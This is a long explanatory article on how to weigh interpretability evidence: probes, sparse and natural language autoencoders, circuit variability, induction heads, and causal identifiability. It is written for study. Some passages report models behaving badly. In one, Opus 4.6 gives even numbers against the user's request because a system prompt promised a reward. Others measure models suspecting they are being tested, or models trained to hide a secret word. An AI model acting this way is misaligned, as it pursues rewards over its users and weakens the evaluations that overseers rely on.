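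Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, another 2018 language model, with probes that separated positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomized copies of BERT. A randomized network still gives each word its own consistent vector, so a probe can learn that "wonderful" tends to occur in positive reviews. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomized copies.

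A third experiment, on Pythia-160M, an open model built for research, had a clearer positive result. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The raw word vectors explained about 45% of the variation, which fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through randomized layers. The final layers of the trained model clearly beat this baseline, so the trained layers evidently do something with the spatial information.

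How much these results matter depends on the claim. If a randomized layer also carries information about sentiment, that doesn't undermine the claim that the original layer carries it, but it does count against the stronger claim that the model learned to work out the sentiment. Even a probe that does better on the original model than on the randomized copies may be tracking something else. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of activations that accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations would not affect whether the model refuses.

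Attribution scores have a similar record. Many attribution methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, word or component. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to matter. Méloux and colleagues cite research in which these maps still looked plausible after researchers randomized the network's weights, and other research in which small changes to an image altered the map but not the prediction. A plausible map is therefore poor evidence that the scores are right. A better check is whether the scores agree with the effects of real interventions on a sample of the components. If they do, attribution is a way to choose which other components to test that takes little compute.

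### Features with automatic descriptions

To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features at a time. It approximates an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$, which is usually zero, is how active the feature is. The full set of directions is called a dictionary. Dictionaries can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to label, so researchers have language models write the descriptions.

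*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a typical scoring method to single neurons. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and describes what they have in common. Using only this description, it sorts 20 new passages into 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that do not. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. In a transformer designed to have few active neurons at a time, the average accuracy over 100 neurons was 0.866, compared with 0.565 in a small conventional one.

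Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured such scores on models that had learned nothing. For Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they compared the trained model, the model before training, and two versions with new random weights of the same overall scale as the trained ones. They also included a control in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

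Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described the features and used the descriptions to judge which words activated them. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smaller models, the randomized versions did worse relative to the trained ones.

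The descriptions of features in the randomized models were often correct. One feature in an untrained model responded to the word "papers", and its description named that word. Most features in the randomized models responded to one word or a few, which made them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. The trained models seem to contain more abstract features, but the average score does not reflect this. Heap and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the scores and do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing real.

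In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders find the right features by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones, which is a concern for anyone looking for a rare behavior.

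Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version, each feature's direction could turn no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting point.

| Test | Fully trained autoencoders | Partly random autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
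| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions learned from the data, so they are not as meaningless as an untrained network. But a geneticist would still give these scores very little weight. If features with random directions get good descriptions nearly as often as normal features do, a good description barely raises the odds that a feature is genuine.

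### Translating activations into text

Anthropic introduced a more ambitious method in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it in three steps:

1. They make two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, will turn an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, will turn the text back into an activation.
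2. They train both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the passages that produced the activations. Without this step, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
3. They reward the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately, and they train the reconstructor alongside it.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

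where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The score is typically 0.3–0.4 after the second step and reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

This procedure does not require the text to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each statement in an explanation separately instead of scoring the text as a whole.

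Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew about this gap and checked the text in other ways. To test whether the two copies had developed a private code, they paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also checked whether the text revealed facts they already knew were in the context, and it did so more often as training went on. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6.

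Another check tested whether editing the text could change the model's behavior. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the text suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model switched to "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. This is decent evidence that the plan was there, although mentioning a mouse might have made the word more likely even without a plan. A second experiment avoided that problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Editing the text again, from "reward" to "penalty", made the model give odd numbers more often. A random change to the activation had a smaller effect.

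Claims about things a model never writes down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, are the hardest to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model toward or away from the idea of a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But in one evaluation, the rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, because the method samples only 50 tokens from each transcript and had missed the relevant passage. In genetic terms, the measure has been validated but not calibrated, since a rate of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the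 time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

### Known errors in the text

The verbalizer often makes false statements about the passage it describes. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. False statements remained common throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

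These error rates are for statements about the input, which anyone can check against the original passage. Statements about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way, so nobody knows whether they are right more or less often. Some of the reasoning in the text may also not be the model's, because the verbalizer is itself a language model and might add its own inferences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the verbalizer does this less than a model that reads the whole conversation, because the verbalizer sees only one activation.

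Later work has reduced the errors somewhat. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true statements and penalized false ones during a short final phase of training, which made the statements substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the text became vague and hedged. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead changed the target so that their verbalizer learns to describe the range of activations that would fit its text. This slowed the growth of false statements in three model families.

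Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the verbalizer's text shows what caused a wrong answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they determined whether the square had misled it by removing the square and checking whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from the verbalizer's text alone whether the square had misled Qwen. The judge's accuracy improved early in training and then stalled, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method helped much. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several activation-reading methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

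The verbalizer's text was better at revealing what the model represented. Qwen could usually identify a book's period or an essay writer's native language more accurately from this text than from the original passage. So these tools seem useful for forming hypotheses about what a model represents, which researchers can then test by intervening.

### Recurrence across prompts

Comparing prompts that produce a behavior with prompts that don't is the closest match to comparing patients with healthy people. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of the prompts where a model deceives the user and on 30% of the prompts where it is honest. Seeing the feature active then triples the odds that the answer is deceptive. It is weaker evidence that the feature causes the deception, because a feature that responds to a topic common in deceptive answers could show the same pattern.

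The comparison needs both passages that activate the feature and passages that don't. A researcher who looks only at the passages that activate it most strongly is like a geneticist who sequences only patients. The scoring method in *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem by including passages that don't activate the neuron.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model began to use it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English whose responses were still in the original language. The prediction about the training data is stronger evidence than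 the five transcripts. A fuller comparison would have included similar prompts that the model answered in English.

Showing that a component is inactive is harder, because the result depends on which tokens one examines. Bazzani and Mossing studied models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. The verbalizer's text mentioned the word far more often when the activations came from the start of the model's reply than from anywhere else, and averaging activations over many tokens made the word harder to detect. But when models invented facts, any token in the invented passage was about equally likely to reveal the invention, so averaging over the passage helped.

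### Features and circuits that change between runs

Before researchers can ask whether a feature recurs across models, they have to be able to find it twice in the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checking whether the reconstruction improved. If it did, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were new in this way, and the rest were variations on features the smaller dictionary already had.

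However, larger dictionaries are not simply more complete. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features and found that many could be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether the model "has an Einstein feature" therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

Even dictionaries of the same size differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's random seed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The model stayed the same, so the differences came entirely from the method. Geneticists would have a similar problem if each sequencing machine divided the genome into genes differently. A feature that appears under several seeds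 and dictionary sizes is a better candidate for a graded claim, although it could still be an artifact of the method rather than a unit the model uses.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied EAP-IG, a popular automatic method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection in a model and keeps the connections with the highest scores. They drew new samples of prompts, paraphrased the prompts, changed the method's settings and added noise to the interventions. The resulting circuits also varied, often having quite different connections.

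A circuit from one run is thus a single draw from a range of possible results. Some of the variation is sampling error, which more prompts would reduce, but some may arise because the model contains several circuits that can do the task. In their dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report how much their findings change across seeds, datasets and analysis choices. For a circuit, researchers could repeat the search on 100 resampled sets of prompts and report how often each connection appears. A connection that appears 95 times deserves more confidence than one that appears 40 times, but both look the same in the usual circuit diagram.

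### Induction heads

The best case for recurrence is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely to come next. It works with a head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the identity of the token before it. At the second "Harry", the induction head attends to the token marked as following "Harry", which is "Potter", and copies it.

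Researchers can recognize an induction head in any transformer by giving the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. In the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that came after the current one the first time. Because the test depends only on what the head does, it works wherever the head is in the model. Features usually have no comparable definition, which is partly why it is hard to tell whether two models share a feature.

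Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for these heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text, which they measured by comparing its errors on the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with two or more layers, this ability improved abruptly early in training, in the same short period that induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot build an ordinary induction head, showed no such jump.

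This meets most of the demands on recurrence evidence. The heads appeared across model sizes and on arbitrary text, they formed during training at the same time as the behavior, and both were missing from one-layer models. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one-layer models could form induction heads, the jump in in-context learning appeared in those models too. Ablating the heads in small models worsened in-context learning. They described their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks, but only correlational for the larger models.

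Later work supported the caution about larger models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated heads in 12 models and measured how well the models learned a new task from a few examples in the prompt. That ability depended mainly on function vector heads rather than induction heads, especially in the larger models. Many of the function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The two studies measured in-context learning differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But the later result shows that induction heads can recur across models without driving every kind of in-context learning.

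### Why a few models are not a population

Thirty-four models may sound like a respectable sample, but they are far from independent. Models from one developer usually share most of their architecture and training data, and different developers train on much of the same public text. If a component appears in all of them, the shared data or architecture may be the reason. Statisticians often allow for this kind of overlap with an effective sample size,

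$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the sample. With 34 models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 2. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 8. Nobody has a reliable value of $\rho$ for language models, but either figure is tiny next to the hundreds of thousands of people in a genetic database. Checkpoints from one training run overlap even more, and are closer to repeated examinations of the same person.

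Geneticists can learn from family studies, even though relatives share a lot of DNA, because inheritance follows known rules. A parent passes on one of two copies of each gene, so a geneticist can calculate how likely it is that several ill relatives would all carry a harmless variant by chance. There is no such rule for how likely two training runs are to produce the same head, so nobody can turn "it appeared in four of five seeds" into odds.

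Geneticists can rule out a variant as the cause of a rare disease if the variant is too common in the population, but a component that is common across models could easily cause a common behavior. To rule out a component, a researcher would have to find it active where the behavior is absent, and comparing prompts is usually a better way to find such cases than comparing models.

Unlike geneticists studying people, interpretability researchers can make their own controls by randomizing a network, retraining a small model with new seeds or removing a layer. This advantage shrinks with scale, because retraining a frontier model many times would be far too expensive. Evidence about recurrence for such a model therefore has to come mostly from smaller related models, and it carries over only if the mechanism stays the same as models grow.

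## What theory says any evidence can establish

More data of the same kind can reduce sampling error, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same results. In the genetic point system, each such result has odds of 1, so multiplying by more of them doesn't change the combined odds. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs a different experiment or an assumption that rules one of them out.

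In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons might carry the answer, or they might supply a constant signal that the model needs for any question of this type. The reduction was similar (24%) on ten new questions, which fits both explanations. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions, the model's preference barely changed. Their activity is nearly the same for every question, so they probably don't carry the answer.

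### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal ladder with refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around refusal.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Someone can predict refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
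| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have made the model refuse this prompt | Whether the change would work on other prompts |

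In Pearl's notation, $p(y \mid h)$ is the probability of refusal among prompts that produce the activity $h$, and $p(y \mid do(h))$ is the probability of refusal when a researcher sets the activity to $h$ regardless of the prompt. These probabilities can differ if something earlier in the network affects both the activity and the refusal.

An intervention result is usually an average over many prompts, which can hide what happens on each one. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 harmful prompts, and 50 of the same 100 after a researcher adds a direction to its activations. The intervention may have turned 20 harmful answers into refusals, or it may have turned 35 harmful answers into refusals and 15 refusals into harmful answers. Someone investigating a particular jailbreak needs to know what happened on that prompt.

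Counterfactual questions are in one respect easier to answer for models than for people, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one change to the model, which is impossible with a patient's life and a genetic variant. Joshi and colleagues still consider most counterfactual claims hard to verify, because the researcher must specify what stays fixed. For example, a model may still refuse after a researcher ablates a refusal head, because backup heads take over. Whether the ablated head was necessary depends on whether the researcher holds the backup heads fixed or lets them respond to its loss.

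### Explanations that the evidence cannot separate

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to begin with an estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could calculate it exactly. For an ablation, this might be the change in the refusal rate over a stated set of prompts. Hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish form an equivalence class. The estimand is identifiable if every hypothesis in the class gives it the same value, even if nobody knows which one is true.

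Their example is a pair of iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal which one, but a magnet will. Without a magnet, a filing's magnetization is therefore not identifiable, though its weight is.

Autoencoders have a similar problem. Suppose one autoencoder has a unit for a text's sentiment and another for its topic. A second autoencoder whose units blend the two can rebuild the activations equally well if its decoder undoes the blending. Requiring sparsity excludes many blends, but several sparse autoencoders may still score about equally well. More varied data can help. Under certain assumptions, some methods can provably separate sentiment from topic if sentiment sometimes changes without topic, but not if the two always change together in the data.

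### The assumptions behind each method

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before researchers can attribute a measured effect to a particular cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists such assumptions for four methods, including causal abstraction, which explains a network by matching parts of it to the steps of a simpler algorithm.

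| Method | What a causal claim assumes | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components cover every route to the behavior, the patch switches on no dormant route, and the measure reflects the property of interest | Some patches do work through dormant routes |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own units, cannot be split further, stand for one concept each and include everything that matters | Larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones lack, and many features split |
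| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention, and the search has not found a statistical accident | Flexible searches find matches even in untrained networks |
| Probing followed by ablation | The information sits in a few neurons or a small subspace, ablation removes all of it, and the change in behavior reflects that concept | Removing a concept completely can conflict with leaving other concepts intact |

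Lin and Liu found no section devoted to these assumptions in any paper they audited. Many papers supported a causal claim with a validation score, such as faithfulness. Lin and Liu object that "validation is not identification". A validation score measures what changed when researchers intervened, but it doesn't show why that change is evidence for one mechanism rather than another. For example, the patch in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network would get a perfect score even though it never touched the unit that carries the signal.

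Lin and Liu follow the practice in economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state their assumptions. An economist might assume, for example, that treating one person doesn't affect another's outcome. Critics then know what to test, though a stated assumption can still be false. Some assumptions in the table are easier to test than others. A researcher can look for a dormant route by patching the whole component, but to show that a circuit covers every route, they would have to rule out every route outside it.

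Geneticists also rely on assumptions, for example that an assay measures the function that matters in the disease. They can check such assumptions indirectly, because an assay that measures the wrong function will tend to misclassify variants in the truth set. Interpretability researchers mostly lack that check, so their conclusions depend more heavily on their assumptions.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

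In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

The researchers first searched for circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fits its activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

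Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They chose two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

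These counts may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so there are few inputs on which an explanation could fail. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Language models learn far more tasks, but nobody has shown that this makes their explanations unique.

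### Alternatives inside language models

Yavuz looked for alternatives in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions required two steps. For example, one question led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activity they had on a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", while doing the same to random neurons never did.

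Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. For 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do it alone. This happened more often when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data. Showing that 12 neurons change an answer therefore doesn't show that the model needs those 12. It also doesn't show that the neurons represent Simba, since activity from unrelated two-step questions also substantially weakened the model's preference for the right answer.

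Alternative circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence of tokens from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and ran the circuit search three times for each condition.

The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules and used their method to correctly detect that the computations differed. The method could still have missed differences at particular token positions or within a component.

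If this pattern is common, the shared core deserves a higher grade than any single circuit diagram. The most stable description may not mention particular components. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that an algorithm can stay the same while the components that implement it change, both during training and across model sizes.

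### How any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic problem with causal abstraction. One of their examples is the indirect object task. A simple algorithm for it has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary) or ABAB (Mary, John, Mary, John). To test whether a network uses the algorithm, researchers go through these steps:

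1. They use an alignment map to convert the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable.
2. They replace those coordinates with their values from another sentence.
3. They convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
4. They check whether the answer is the one the algorithm predicts after the same swap.

The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map only has to be reversible, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof needs a few other conditions, mainly that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large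 enough to hold the algorithm's steps.

A flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. If a layer still contains the whole input, the map can calculate the variable from it and then set activations that lead to the required answer. A perfect score may therefore reflect the map's computation more than the network's.

In experiments with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. The scores of linear maps followed the largest model's progress during training much more closely. That is a reason to prefer linear maps, but they could miss some features that seem to be non-linear. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

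In a stricter test, the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and its accuracy was low. The map had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general way the network tracks the order of names.

### Two accounts of the same networks

Researchers have also disputed which explanation to choose for networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group, $S_5$, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the result of doing both in sequence.

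*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) proposed instead that neurons track sets of rearrangements, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. If the correct answer is outside a neuron's set, the neuron makes the network favor answers outside that set.

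Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts had correctly described individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how the network multiplies the matrices, and the account by Stander and colleagues was consistent with many possible weights.

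In Wu and colleagues' own account, the network learns a small set of vectors that the rearrangements swap among themselves, and it needs at least one neuron for each pair of vectors. This also explained a previously unexplained finding that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The more common kind needs at least 5 vectors and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

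Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a high minimum in less time than it takes to try every input. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$. The explanation based on sets gave a minimum of 0% for all of them, while their own gave at least 95% for 45 networks. Their own explanation gave 0% for most of the others, and many of the networks with a minimum of 0% turned out to deviate from it. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

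A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the researchers may have been too pessimistic when they translated the explanation into a program. Given what Wu and colleagues found, the two earlier accounts seem closer to incomplete than to contradictory, which is how Lan and colleagues describe them.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network where the account could not be true and got results in the same direction. Opposite results might have refuted the account, but the results Stander and colleagues got were only weak evidence for it. A grading scheme that gives credit for every successful intervention would have overrated the account.

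### When an audit can do without the true mechanism

However, an auditor may not need to know the unique true mechanism. If a claim correctly predicts what an intervention will do within a stated range, the auditor can rely on it even if other explanations make the same predictions. Similarly, physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian version of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues describe as positing different entities but predicting the same results.

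*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts much of this reply. It argues that even the contrived maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof give control over the network, in principle. For one precisely defined behavior of one network at one time, it is hard to see what more an explanation could offer. But people usually want to know how a system will behave on inputs they haven't tried, after further training, or on a task with no precise boundaries. Explanations that fit the tested inputs equally well may lead to different predictions in all three cases.

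*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that has to choose grammatical gender. A signal inside the model may represent gender directly, or it may represent profession, which the model uses as a stand-in for gender. Both readings can fit the results of repeated tests on ordinary sentences, but they should lead to different predictions for a sentence about a male nurse. An engineer who wants to remove the bias needs to know which reading is right.

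Joshi and colleagues similarly object to judging interpretability by practical success alone. They cite model edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that failed on unfamiliar data. But they agree that different uses need different amounts of detail. Steering may require only the group of dimensions that holds a concept, while editing a single fact requires separating the individual features.

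The reply works best for a claim that an intervention has a certain effect. It fails for a claim that there is no other route to a behavior, and a developer needs that claim if a safety case relies on monitoring one component. More tests of that component won't reveal other routes, so the developer would have to search for them and show that the search can find such routes where they are known to exist.

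### What a top grade could mean

The claim "this is the mechanism" would need evidence against every rival explanation to earn a top grade, and no current method provides that for a language model. Even Wu and colleagues' proofs, which show that an explanation accounts for a network's accuracy, do not rule out other explanations.

A narrower claim could earn a top grade. For example, a developer might claim that adding a certain direction, at a certain strength, makes one version of a model refuse at least 99% of English requests for malware. The developer would need to state this claim before testing it, draw new prompts at random from the stated range, and separately test prompts for which rival explanations predict different results. If the model refused all 300 randomly drawn prompts, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1%. That figure would apply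 only to prompts drawn in the same way, not to jailbreaks designed to defeat the intervention or to later versions of the model.

"Pathogenic", the top class in genetics, is also a limited claim. A laboratory can call a variant pathogenic on two strong pieces of evidence from patients and families, without knowing what the variant does to the protein. The label means the variant causes the disease, but the disease may have other causes. Doctors can use the label because they don't assume a patient without the variant is safe from the disease. A developer who disables one component and concludes that the model is safe would be assuming that nothing else in the model can cause the behavior.

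## Proposals for grading claims about components

Several research groups have proposed ways to grade claims about components, or at least make them easier to judge. Most of the proposals date from 2026. Depending on the proposal, the grade applies to a single claim, a method, a paper or a description of an entire network.

### What the proposals borrow

Grading causal evidence is much older than the genetic scheme. In 1965, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for deciding whether an association, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, is causal. They include how strong the association is, whether different studies agree, whether the supposed cause comes first and whether larger doses have larger effects. Hill intended people to weigh them together, not use them as a checklist. GRADE, a system from 2004, rates medical evidence as high, moderate, low or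 very low. Reviewers lower the rating if studies conflict, address a somewhat different question or give imprecise estimates, or if unfavorable results probably went unpublished. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* cites both Hill and GRADE as sources for its tiers.

No published proposal appears to borrow from variant classification. Lan and colleagues name GRADE as a precedent, along with a set of rules for writing reliable C++ code and a reporting standard for microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. The microarray standard comes from biology, but it covers what researchers must report rather than how to weigh their evidence.

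### The Mechanistic Validity ladder

The most detailed proposal is Mechanistic Validity, a framework on a website that names no author. It seems to have no accompanying paper, so its verdicts are only as authoritative as the reasons given for them. The page described there as the framework's organizing spine is dated 16 May 2026.

The framework applies to claims that a component carries out a particular computation in a particular model. It has about 27 criteria, which Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* sorts into these groups:

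- **Construct validity:** the claim names something clear enough to test.
- **Measurement validity:** the measurements are reliable.
- **Internal validity:** the experiments show that the component does the computation.
- **External validity:** the finding holds beyond the original prompts and model.
- **Interpretive validity:** the explanation goes no further than the evidence.

A claim can then reach one of five tiers. Each tier requires everything in the tiers below it.

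| Tier | Minimum additional evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined component, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablating the component changes the behavior more than ablating a random set of the same size, and the effect is reasonably large |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The component is sufficient and specific, and the result holds up when researchers vary at least two of these three things: the prompt template, the ablation method and the random seed |
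| 4. Triangulated | At least two methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism appears on new kinds of prompts or in another model size |
| 5. Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every part does, have confirmed a new numerical prediction and have tested where the mechanism stops working |

Tier 3 also requires "calibration", which here means only that researchers compare their score with a published one for the same task and model. Unlike in genetics, they don't have to show how often such a score is right.

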